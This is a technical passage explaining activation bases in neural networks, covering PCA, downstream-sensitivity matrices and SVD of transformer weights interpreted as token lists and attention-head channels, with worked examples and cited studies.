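# Activation bases defined by what later network weights respond to

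## Choosing directions in a layer by what later weights respond to

An activation basis is a set of directions for describing what happens inside one layer of a neural network. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. The simplest description of that vector lists one number for each neuron (unit) in the layer. But the vector is also a point in a space, and the same point can be described using different axes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they compute, look for axes that give coordinates a person can interpret. One family of proposals treats the directions to which later weights respond most as the natural ones.

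### Neurons and the residual stream

Researchers first tried using individual neurons as directions. In 2015 and 2016, people inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). But neurons tend to fire on many unrelated inputs, which Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call a key challenge in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They attribute part of the difficulty to degenerate parameters, which are weights that can change without changing what the network computes.

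For example, suppose a layer of two neurons adds (1, 1) to its activation vector for French text and (1, −1) for a question. The first neuron then rises for both, so nobody could tell from that neuron alone which had occurred. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) separate the two cases perfectly, but they don't line up with the neurons.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, most of this takes place in the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from the stream by multiplying it by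 a weight matrix, and write to it by adding the output of another weight matrix. The stream does no processing itself. Information that one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it, so an early layer can add something that only a layer near the end uses.

### Rotating the axes without changing the function

Because layers read from and write to the stream through matrices, its coordinates are arbitrary in the sense that the weights can compensate for a rotation. For example, let W be a weight matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), and let f = (3, 1) be an activation vector. The product Wf is (26, 9). If we rotate f by a quarter turn to get (−1, 3), and replace W by a matrix with rows (−8, 6) and (3, 4), the product is again (26, 9). In general, if R is a rotation then RᵀR is the identity matrix, so (WRᵀ)(Rf) = Wf. The new weights that read the stream undo the rotation. Weights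 that write to the stream need R on their output side, so that they write in the new coordinates. *ARO* (2026), a work on training methods, explains that the same rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

Transformers also rescale the stream before a layer uses it, but the common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, uses this to rotate whole transformers without changing their output, after first folding any coordinate-by-coordinate rescaling into the neighbouring weights. The hidden neurons inside an MLP layer can't be freely rotated in this way, because a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately.

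Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a 200-million-parameter language model with RMSNorm normalisation. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that read from or wrote to the residual stream. The loss was about 3.02 before the change, and its average increase was far smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

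They also found that, in a normally trained model, activations reached extreme values in between 20 and 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 coordinates. The algebra does not predict this difference between the trained coordinates and randomly chosen ones. They tentatively attributed it to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter and so gives the existing coordinates a special role. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation by showing that a small model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had no such special coordinates. Training can therefore make particular axes special, but the function that the network computes neither requires these special axes nor determines which axes are used.

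### Variance and the directions that nothing reads

The usual way to pick axes without relying on neurons is principal component analysis (PCA), which Jeffrey Elman applied to the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991. PCA finds perpendicular axes and orders them by how much variance they explain, as described in a tutorial for neuroscientists, *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025). It uses the activation Gram matrix G, the average of ffᵀ over inputs, where f is the layer's activation vector. For a direction u of length one, uᵀGu is the mean squared size of the activations along u. The PCA axes are the eigenvectors of G, the directions that G stretches without turning, and their eigenvalues are the amounts of variation along them. Most users subtract the mean activation first, since otherwise a large constant offset counts as variation.

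Suppose a layer has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and four inputs produce the activation vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their mean is zero, and G is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. PCA therefore ranks the horizontal direction first, since it has nine times the variance of the vertical one.

Now suppose the next weight matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). It sends both (3, 1) and (−3, 1) to (1, 2), because the horizontal direction lies in its null space, the set of vectors it sends to zero. PCA ranks that direction first, even though nothing after this layer depends on it. A criterion based on downstream sensitivity scores the direction zero and discards it.

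Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, saw apparent examples of such directions in small transformers they had trained on modular addition. They treat the case where the layer feeds straight into a linear map as trivial, because an analyst could run PCA after the map, but PCA has no simple fix for leftover information in the residual stream. The test for irrelevance is also stricter in the residual stream than in the toy example. A direction in the null space of one matrix still passes to later layers, so it is irrelevant only if no later component responds to it.

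Variance can also be misleading in less extreme cases. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network in which an easy feature and a harder one played similar computational roles, but the easy feature explained about ten times as much of the variance in the activations. PCA would favour the easy feature for reasons that have little to do with how the network uses the two features.

### Read directions and write directions

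To measure what later weights respond to, the simplest case is a single weight matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix into pairs of directions with a gain for each pair. Write rᵢ for the directions on the input side, wᵢ for those on the output side and σᵢ for the gains. Then

Wf = σ₁(r₁·f)w₁ + σ₂(r₂·f)w₂ + …

The matrix takes the component of f along each read direction rᵢ, multiplies it by the gain, and adds that multiple of the write direction wᵢ to the result. The read directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the write directions. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares each read-write pair to a neuron in an MLP layer, which also has an input direction and an output direction, although neurons add a nonlinearity and their directions need not be orthogonal.

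For example, the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) sends (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 5). Its read directions are therefore (0.6, 0.8), with gain 10, and (0.8, −0.6), with gain 5. Its write directions are the horizontal and vertical axes of the output. A step along (0.6, 0.8) moves the output twice as far as a step of the same length along (0.8, −0.6), and no step of that length moves it further. A direction with gain zero would lie in the null space.

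"Read" and "write" directions mean the same thing however a paper writes multiplication, but the standard terms, left and right singular vectors, swap roles with the notation. The read directions are the right singular vectors in papers that write Wx, with the activation vector as a column, and the left singular vectors in papers that write xW, with the activation vector as a row. *QuaRot* uses the row form, and *The Local Interaction Basis* uses columns in its main text and rows in its pseudocode.

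### From one matrix to everything downstream

A single weight matrix leaves out the nonlinearities and all the layers that follow. The Jacobian J includes their effects. It is the matrix of first derivatives of some later activations, or of the network's final outputs, with respect to the activations of the layer under study. Entry (i, j) is the rate at which later value i changes as activation j changes. If the layer's activations change by a small step v, the later values change by approximately Jv.

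Unlike a weight matrix, the Jacobian J depends on the input. Suppose the next layer leaves the horizontal coordinate unchanged and applies 2·ReLU to the vertical one. At the activation vector (3, 1), J has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the layer doubles a small vertical change. At (3, −1), ReLU outputs zero and the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so a small vertical change has no effect on the output.

The sensitivity matrix M averages over such differences by taking the mean of JᵀJ over inputs. For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the mean squared length of Jv, which is the average squared downstream effect of a small step along v. The eigenvectors of M, ordered by eigenvalue, rank directions by this effect, while those of G rank them by variation. For the four inputs used above, the horizontal entry of M is 1 and the vertical entry is the average of 4, 4, 0 and 0, which is 2. M therefore ranks the vertical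 direction first, while G, whose horizontal and vertical entries are 9 and 1, ranks the horizontal direction first. If the average includes only the two inputs with a negative vertical coordinate, the vertical entry of M is zero, and the vertical direction would be discarded.

When everything downstream is one matrix W, the Jacobian is W at every input, so M equals WᵀW. The eigenvectors of M are then the read directions of W, and its eigenvalues are the squared gains, 100 and 25 in the example. The SVD of a weight matrix is therefore the special case that needs no data, but it does not account for any other downstream computation.

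Work on compression offers one test of whether considering sensitivity improves on using variance alone in a large model. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) removed directions from the residual streams of several language models. The earlier method SliceGPT removes the directions with the least activation variation, which amounts to PCA on G without subtracting the mean. Thrash et al. also computed a matrix H, related to M, that measures the downstream effect as a change in the model's predicted probabilities. They scored a single direction u by the product of uᵀGu and uᵀHu. To remove many directions at once, they approximated this rule.

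At a pruning rate of 30% on Llama 3.2 3B, the divergence between the original model's predictions and the pruned model's fell from 1.58 under SliceGPT to 0.94. Average accuracy on downstream tasks rose from 47.4% to 49.4%, compared with 60.6% for the unpruned model. On Mistral 7B the divergence fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. A more telling check held the size of the activation error fixed and varied only its direction. Errors along directions with higher scores under H generally did more damage to the predictions. Sensitivity evidently carries information that variance lacks, though the best rule in these experiments used both. Pruning tests only how much a direction affects the model's predictions, and a direction with a large effect may still be impossible for a person to interpret.

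### Superposition, and two questions for every basis

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. This works tolerably well if only a few of the features are active at once, because they then seldom interfere.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions chosen from a large set. This set can contain more directions than the layer has dimensions, which an orthogonal basis cannot. SAEs therefore suit superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

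Bushnaq, Heimersheim and their co-authors chose to work from the alternative hypothesis, that a layer has no more features than dimensions and that the features simply don't line up with neurons. Most of the bases built from singular vectors, G or M depend on some form of that hypothesis. Each proposal, whether an orthogonal basis or a sparse dictionary, must be judged by whether its directions mean anything to a human reader and whether they stay the same when the inputs used to compute them change.

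## Singular vectors of weight matrices read as lists of tokens

The SVD of a weight matrix ranks directions by gain, but each direction is a list of about a thousand numbers that a reader can't interpret directly. In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*, Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed a way to turn these numbers into words. They reported that most of the leading singular vectors in the later layers of OpenAI's GPT-2 language models correspond to groups of related tokens.

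### From a direction to a list of tokens

The last matrix in a language model, the unembedding, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final residual stream gives the token's logit, a score that determines how probable the model makes that token. Since all layers share the same stream, one can also multiply the unembedding by a direction from an earlier layer, as if that direction had reached the end unchanged. Researchers already did this with activation vectors and called it the logit lens. Millidge and Black did it with weights, in four steps:

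1. Choose a weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. Compute its SVD and keep the singular vectors on a side that has the same dimension as the stream.
3. Multiply each of these vectors by the unembedding, which gives one score per token.
4. List the highest-scoring tokens and look for something they have in common.

For attention, they used a product of two matrices. Each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, has a value matrix that extracts something from the stream at one position in the text and an output matrix that writes the result into the stream at another. Their product, the value-output matrix, maps the stream to itself, so its read and write directions both have the stream's dimension. In an MLP layer, the input matrix reads from the stream and the output matrix writes to it, so only the input matrix's read directions and the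 output matrix's write directions have that dimension.

For example, suppose a head's value-output matrix is the one decomposed earlier, with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), whose strongest read direction (0.6, 0.8) is paired with the write direction (1, 0). Suppose the unembedding rows are (4, 0) for "fire", (3, 1) for "flame", (0, 5) for "camp" and (−4, 0) for "ice". The write direction gives these tokens the scores 4, 3, 0 and −4, so its list begins with "fire" and "flame". The read direction gives them 2.4, 2.6, 4 and −2.4, so its list begins with "camp". The write list alone would show that the head promotes words about fire, but not that it responds to "camp".

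The SVD does not fix the sign of each pair of read and write directions, because reversing both gives the same matrix. In the example, reversing them would put "ice" at the top of the write list. Millidge and Black therefore looked at both ends of each vector's token list. The two ends often held different aspects of one theme, and sometimes opposites. For one vector from a head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, the list had fire at one end and ice at the other.

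### What Millidge and Black found in GPT-2

For attention heads, Millidge and Black read the singular vectors on the side that writes the head's output. Another head in layer 22 had a general theme of reading and writing, with separate vectors for written things, recordings, newspapers and social media. A head's first singular vector usually listed only very common words. Davis Brown noticed something similar in VGG-16, an image classifier, where the top singular direction tended to respond to a fur or hair texture common to many classes. Some heads gave no readable lists. The method also had little success with the query-key matrices, which determine where a head attends. Millidge and Black suggested that these matrices do mostly syntactic work, which a list of tokens would not reveal.

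For their most careful count, on the read side, they took 40 singular vectors of the MLP input matrix in each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium and judged all 960 lists by hand, at about three a minute. A list passed if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one meaning. Lists that mixed several meanings failed, and so did most doubtful cases. The share that passed rose almost steadily with depth. Around layer 5 most vectors were unreadable, while in the later layers they described about 70 to 80% of the top 50 vectors as highly interpretable.

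To cover more models, they gave the lists to GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model, and asked it to name what the tokens had in common or say that they shared no meaning. They used a second prompt to check whether the label was right, and counted a direction only if it passed both steps. They tested the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share that passed typically rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones, with no clear difference between the input and output matrices.

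These figures are rough. Millidge and Black had no correct labels to compare against, and they warned that GPT-3 tended to invent meanings, which the second prompt only partly corrected. They also noted a major inconsistency between the hand labels and GPT-3's. A layer's first directions seemed less readable than its middle ones when labelled by hand, but not when labelled by GPT-3. One worked example in the prompt may have contributed. It describes a list of punctuation marks and common words as mostly prepositions, although only five of the fifteen entries are. The first singular vector often produces this kind of list, which the human labellers rejected.

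### Removing a direction from the weights

Millidge and Black also tested whether the lists predict what a direction does. Because the SVD writes a matrix as a sum of read-write pairs, one can delete a pair by subtracting it:

W′ = W − σᵢwᵢrᵢᵀ

On a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire", deleting the "fire" pair from the head in layer 22 lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other pairs from the same head did. Deleting the "ice" pair raised that log-probability.

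The result shows that the head writes along this direction on such a prompt. But it is weaker evidence for the direction as a unit than it looks, because part of the result follows from arithmetic. Layer 22 is the second-to-last layer, so most of what it writes reaches the unembedding directly. If a head writes along the unembedding row for "fire", removing that contribution will lower the logit for "fire". The head's other write directions are orthogonal to this one and will usually affect that logit less. Millidge and Black also found that deleting a pair from one head or MLP layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they attributed to similar processing in many layers at once.

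### Reading both sides of an attention head

*Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) examined the read side of attention heads as well as the write side. It used the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Molina compared write directions with the token embeddings, which GPT-2 also uses as its unembedding. For read directions, Molina first applied the layer's normalisation parameters to the embeddings, to put them in the form the head receives.

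Molina found no interpretable heads in layer 0, one in layer 5, and nine of twelve in layer 11, the last layer. The head in layer 5 dealt with terms from politics and chemistry. In layer 11, one head dealt with jobs and industries. Its read and write lists paired "Dairy" with "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture), "engine" with "drivers" and "trading" with "Sales". Others handled gender words, place names or personal names. The pairs are more informative than either list alone because they suggest what the head does with its input.

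The count is not directly comparable with the percentages for GPT-2 medium, because Molina judged whole heads by inspection. The nine also include two heads devoted largely to punctuation and formatting, and one that mostly returned something similar to its input. The readable heads did not always have the largest effects. When Molina passed common nouns through the last layer, heads that promoted tokens such as "the" and "and" produced the largest outputs, while heads that preserved the noun's meaning usually produced smaller ones.

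### Sparse sums of concepts in CLIP

A list of nearest tokens can leave out much of what a direction represents. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, give the example of a vector for a red apple, which might be labeled either "apple" or "red" if the list has no phrase for both. They studied CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared space, and described each singular vector as a weighted sum of several concepts from ConceptNet, a collection of about 1.35 million words and phrases.

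The algorithm builds the weighted sum one concept at a time. At each step, it scores every candidate by its similarity to the part of the vector still unexplained, plus a constant λ times its average similarity to the concepts already chosen. It then adds the highest-scoring candidate and recomputes the weights, which must not be negative. For one vector in the last layer, the weights were 0.31 for "pink red", 0.16 for "red telephone", and smaller values for three other phrases about red.

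Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity by the cosine similarity between the original vector and the sum, and asked a language model to rate the coherence of the concepts from 1 to 5. Choosing the concepts most similar to the vector, much as a token list does, gave coherent explanations but poor reconstructions, even with 50 concepts. Choosing concepts for reconstruction alone gave better fidelity but less coherence. The new algorithm rewards coherence directly and, as one would expect, came out between the two. So a list can be easy to read because it covers only a narrow part of the vector.

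Most of the study concerns write directions in the value-output matrices of the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model. Gentile and colleagues repeated the analysis on the last layer's read directions and found slightly lower fidelity. They suggest that read directions fit the final output space less well because they pick up what earlier layers have written. The read and write directions in a pair can also differ in meaning. In a head devoted to colours, one pair read orange and wrote purple, and another read yellow and wrote blue.

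They then used the explanations to edit the model. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that do not match their habitat, and CLIP often relies on the background. A language model rated how strongly each vector's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the gain of the related vectors to zero. They compared this with removing the same number of random vectors, and with removing whole heads chosen by TextSpan, an earlier method that labels heads from their activations on images.

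| Edit to CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Chosen singular vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is better evidence than the deletion of "fire", because the labels predicted an effect on a task and random removals did not produce it. But most of the improvement also appears when whole heads are removed, so the evidence for removing single vectors is only the remaining 0.9 and 2.6 percentage points. In another test, readable labels gave the researchers very little control. After they suppressed vectors whose concepts related to unsafe content, the model returned the matching safe image in its top ten results for 29.5% of unsafe text queries, up from 29.3%. With unsafe images as queries, the figure rose from 38.9% to 40.4%.

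### From a coherent list to a unit of computation

A coherent list shows that a direction lies close to the unembedding rows of some related tokens. The network uses the direction as a unit only if activations also vary along it and later layers respond to it in a way that fits the label. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) write in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that "sound justification" for inferring features from singular vectors has been lacking. Experiments that intervene on single directions within attention heads provide part of that justification.

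One can test the list itself by adding a write direction to the stream and seeing which logits change. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, did this in Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. They split each output matrix into blocks of columns and computed the SVD of each block. They then added the write directions to the stream on up to eight short texts and compared the average change in logits with the scores the unembedding predicts. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the unembedding predicts the order of the changes perfectly.

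| Layers | MLP output matrix | Attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The token list is a good description of what a direction does in the last layer, but it is almost uninformative in the early MLP layers, because later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output. Millidge and Black, Molina, and Gentile and colleagues all observed that interpretability rises with depth. Later directions may be more meaningful, but the unembedding is also a better tool for reading them. Gentile and colleagues offer both explanations for the trend in CLIP.

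### Chance and the structure of the unembedding

A score of 70 or 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random direction would pass. Millidge and Black applied their method to random Gaussian matrices and saw no semantic structure, but they did not report hand-labelled or GPT-3 scores for these matrices. In an informal check on GPT-2 large, posted to a discussion forum, perhaps one random direction in five had many related tokens among its ten nearest, such as third-person verbs. This check used different criteria, but a chance rate of that size would matter more for the 40–50% scores in early layers than for the 80–90% scores in late ones.

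The unembedding itself also contains clusters of tokens. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) computed its SVD in three models and scored the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions by the average cosine similarity between their unembedding rows. The highest score in Gemma-2-2B was 0.88, for a group of English words spelled with the long s, as they were before the nineteenth century. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best-scoring groups consisted of Korean characters. Tokens can therefore score highly because they share a spelling or script, even if they have no common meaning.

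If a singular vector from an earlier layer partly aligns with one of the unembedding's leading directions, the unembedding will return a coherent list of tokens for it whatever the earlier matrix does. A comparison with random Gaussian matrices doesn't rule this out, because their singular vectors don't tend to align with these directions, but the singular vectors of trained weights might. A stricter control would use random directions with the same overlap with the unembedding as the real singular vectors.

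Other baselines test whether the network uses a direction, not what the direction means. Manvi and Tajreen measured the share of a layer's squared output size that falls along each direction. In the layers they list, this share was 5 to 10 percentage points higher for singular vectors of the whole attention output matrix than for random directions, and 1 to 2 points higher for those of the MLP output matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of transformer weights with those expected of random matrices. Both the largest and the smallest depart from the random pattern, so a survey of the top 30 or 50 directions can miss learned structure.

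When two singular values are equal, the weights also determine only the plane that each pair of directions spans, not the individual directions. One can rotate the two read directions within their plane, and the two write directions in the same way, and still have a valid SVD. If the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix the directions thoroughly. After readers raised this point, Millidge and Black replotted the singular values of a head and replied that the values fall off roughly exponentially, with none very close to its neighbours.

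### Normalisation and nonlinearities

Millidge and Black left out the normalisation step that comes before a layer reads from the stream. This step rescales the whole vector, which doesn't change its direction, but it usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can change the directions of the singular vectors substantially. In the example above, the strongest read direction was (0.6, 0.8). If normalisation first doubles the horizontal coordinate, the effective matrix has rows (12, 8) and (8, −3), and its strongest read direction is about (0.92, 0.40), roughly 30 degrees from the original.

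Gentile and colleagues avoid this by first folding the learned factors into the weights, as *QuaRot* does, and then computing the SVD. CLIP's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so they remove the direction in which all coordinates are equal from the weights. With these changes, the read directions are directions in the stream itself.

Nonlinearities are harder to deal with. A head's value-output matrix has none, although the attention pattern still determines how much each position contributes. In an MLP layer, a nonlinearity separates the input matrix from the output matrix, and the SVD of the input matrix ignores both the nonlinearity and how strongly each neuron affects the output. Suppose the input matrix has rows (0, 10) and (1, 0), followed by ReLU. The SVD ranks the vertical direction first, with a gain of 10, although ReLU blocks small vertical changes whenever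 the vertical coordinate is negative. The read directions that Millidge and Black labelled are therefore those that move the hidden neurons most before the nonlinearity, and the whole layer may respond more to other directions.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) accept this limit in *Beyond Components* and decompose the two MLP matrices separately. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) pair each singular vector that detects an input pattern with a vector that carries its effect, and measure how much these pairs contribute directly to GPT-2's predictions. Manvi and Tajreen found that one of the raw MLP input matrices in Gemma failed their tests, but passed in all 26 layers once they accounted for the gate, a second set of activations that multiplies the matrix's output. They did this mostly by scaling each hidden unit by its average gate value over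 a body of text, so the nonlinearity is included only as an average and the result no longer comes from the weights alone. According to Goodfire (2026), an interpretability company, researchers have made little progress in understanding how parameters and nonlinearities compute together.

### The choice of vocabulary

The set of words available to describe a direction also affects the results. Gentile and colleagues compared ConceptNet with three smaller collections, the smallest with 3,498 image descriptions, and ConceptNet gave the best reconstructions with every method they tried. They attribute this to ConceptNet's finer distinctions, such as between shades of red. ConceptNet also contains unsafe terms that two of the other collections leave out, and without them no vector could be labeled unsafe. But a very large collection will tend to fit any direction better, even a random one, so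 better reconstructions don't by themselves show that the concepts are the right ones.

A language model's own tokens are a still narrower vocabulary, with many word fragments and no phrases. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found evidence that tokens may be poorly suited to describing some concepts. One can locate a concept in the stream by taking the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts. In five model families, these differences lay mostly along directions in which the unembedding rows vary little, whereas differences between unembedding rows lay along directions in which the rows vary a lot. A matrix could therefore respond to a meaningful concept along a direction that hardly separates tokens. That direction's token list would look like noise, and a labeller following Millidge and Black's rules would mark the direction as uninterpretable.

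## Singular vectors of attention heads tested on tasks

Token lists worked poorly for the query-key matrices of attention heads. These matrices write nothing to the residual stream, so their singular vectors have no direct effect on the model's predictions. Researchers have instead studied these vectors on tasks where they already knew roughly what each head does.

The results bear on whether a few singular directions are enough to carry out a task, and on whether each of these directions is a feature, meaning that it represents one thing and the network uses it that way. The first doesn't imply the second, because two directions that span a plane are enough for any computation in that plane, even if the features point diagonally between them.

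### The attention score as a sum over pairs

To decide where to attend from one token, a head compares that token's activation vector r, the query, with the vector s of each available token, the keys. It multiplies r by a query matrix and s by a key matrix, and takes the dot product of the results. This gives the attention score

rᵀW_QᵀW_Ks = rᵀΩs

where Ω = W_QᵀW_K is the query-key matrix. The score is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in r when s is fixed and linear in s when r is fixed. A softmax then turns the scores of all the keys into shares of attention that add up to 1. With the SVD of Ω, the score becomes a sum:

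rᵀΩs = σ₁(u₁·r)(v₁·s) + σ₂(u₂·r)(v₂·s) + …

Each term pairs a direction uᵢ, read at the query token, with a direction vᵢ, read at the key token. The term is large only if the query token has a large component along uᵢ and the key token has a large component along vᵢ. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions but each head's queries and keys have only 64, so a head has at most 64 such pairs.

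For example, let Ω be the matrix decomposed earlier, which pairs u₁ = (1, 0) with v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) at gain 10, and u₂ = (0, 1) with v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) at gain 5. Take the query r = (1, 2) and two keys:

| Key | Pair with gain 10 | Pair with gain 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.2) | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 | 20 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 10 |

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, and here the whole difference comes from the pair with the smaller gain. So the pair with the largest gain does not necessarily determine where the head attends.

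### Low-rank channels between heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) used singular vectors to study how one attention head's output affects a later head. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul handed a cup to" with "Anna". Earlier research had found "mover" heads that copy a name to the output and "inhibition" heads that make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. An inhibition head's output must therefore contain something that a mover head's query-key matrix responds to.

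An existing measure, the composition score, divides the size of the product of two matrices by the product of their sizes, where a matrix's size ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to pick out the heads already known to interact. Merullo and colleagues instead split the earlier head's value-output matrix into its read-write pairs and scored each pair against the later matrix, Ω. For a pair with write direction w, the gain cancels and the score reduces to |Ωᵀw| / ‖Ω‖, which is the later matrix's sensitivity to w. In one inhibition head, a single pair scored five standard deviations above the average for that head.

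They then deleted pairs and measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the best-scoring pair from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but had little effect in one of the four heads. They also tested keeping only one pair in each inhibition head. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the best-scoring pairs, and to 0.04 with the pairs that had the largest gain. Ranking by downstream sensitivity worked better than ranking by the matrix's own gain.

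One of these write directions also had a clear meaning. Replacing the head's output with a positive multiple of it made the mover head avoid one of the two name positions, and a negative multiple made it avoid the other, whatever the names were. Interventions like this can mislead because an artificial change may activate a pathway that is normally dormant. To check for this, the researchers swapped the values along these directions between prompts that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name, but made it choose the other name in only 35% of cases.

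Longer lists needed more directions. In a task where the model had to name the one item missing from a repeated list, changing one direction could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last item. Changing three together could move it to items in between, and each item had its own region of the three-dimensional space. Choosing a region that suited the correct answer raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. With about ten items, the regions became small and fragmented. So the channel is low-dimensional, but an item's position corresponds to a region of the space, not to one singular vector. A search for a similar channel between the heads that attend to the previous token and the heads that continue repeated sequences found none.

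### Conditions for alignment

To study why a singular vector should align with a feature, Franco and colleagues built a small model whose features they could observe directly. The model stores N features as directions in D dimensions, and each token is the sum of its features, weighted by their strengths. One part of the training loss trains the model to recover these strengths from the token, and the other trains an attention head to give high scores to chosen pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key.

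Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs of opposite directions. When a head had to detect one pair of features, its query-key matrix developed one large singular value. The two corresponding singular vectors aligned with the two features, which became orthogonal to all the others. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 chosen pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the gains followed the strengths of the target scores.

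Their main theorem covers fixed features and one pair, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. With more features than dimensions, no matrix can respond to this pair and ignore every other pair. The theorem takes as its target the matrix that comes closest in the least-squares sense, and proves that training recovers it:

Ω = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

Here α is a positive constant, Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all query features, and Σ_Y is the same sum for key features. The proof uses the fact that two sets of scores give the same softmax only if they differ by a constant. Subtracting one key's score from another's removes this constant. Since the queries and the differences between keys vary in every direction, only one matrix satisfies all the resulting equations.

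The singular vectors are therefore whitened features. If the features spread equally in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and each singular vector aligns exactly with its feature. Otherwise the singular vector tilts away from the feature. Suppose x₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and the other features lie mostly near the horizontal axis, so that Σ_X is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (0.15, 0.8), which is about 26 degrees away from x₁. The head responds less to the horizontal direction because many irrelevant features lie near it.

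A second theorem bounds this tilt when the features are close to evenly spread. Let c be the size of the largest relative deviation from an even spread, and suppose it is the same for queries and keys. The bound applies only if 4c² + 4c is below 1, which requires c to be below about 0.21. Franco and colleagues estimated c in GPT-2 small, using sparse autoencoder directions as stand-ins for features, and found values between 10 and 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that model.

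They argue that alignment can still hold, because in a ten-dimensional version of their model the mean cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 across nearly this whole range. But they scored each feature by its best match among all ten singular vectors. A random direction in ten dimensions has an average best match of about 0.61, so 0.75 is not much above chance. They also stretched the features along only one random direction, which may be milder than the unevenness in a real model.

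Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X, which undoes the whitening, improved alignment considerably. Under the theorem's assumptions, the activation covariance is proportional to Σ_X, so one could estimate the correction from data. The corrected directions would then depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

Singular vectors are orthogonal, so several features can align with several of them only if the features are nearly orthogonal too. A third theorem explains how this could arise. Once one pair has aligned, a penalty on overlap between features pushes the next key feature to be orthogonal to the first, as long as this doesn't make the attention scores worse. In a training run with four pairs, the singular vectors and features aligned one pair at a time, starting with the pair that had the highest target score.

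Apart from uneven features, alignment should fail in at least four situations:

- The head has to detect more pairs than it has dimensions. In a five-dimensional head given up to ten pairs, the weakest pairs all shared the singular direction with the smallest gain.
- Two pairs have nearly equal gains, so that the weights don't fix the individual directions. The experiments gave every pair a different target score.
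- The features appear too rarely in training. With the default settings, alignment broke down when each feature was present in less than about 4% of tokens.
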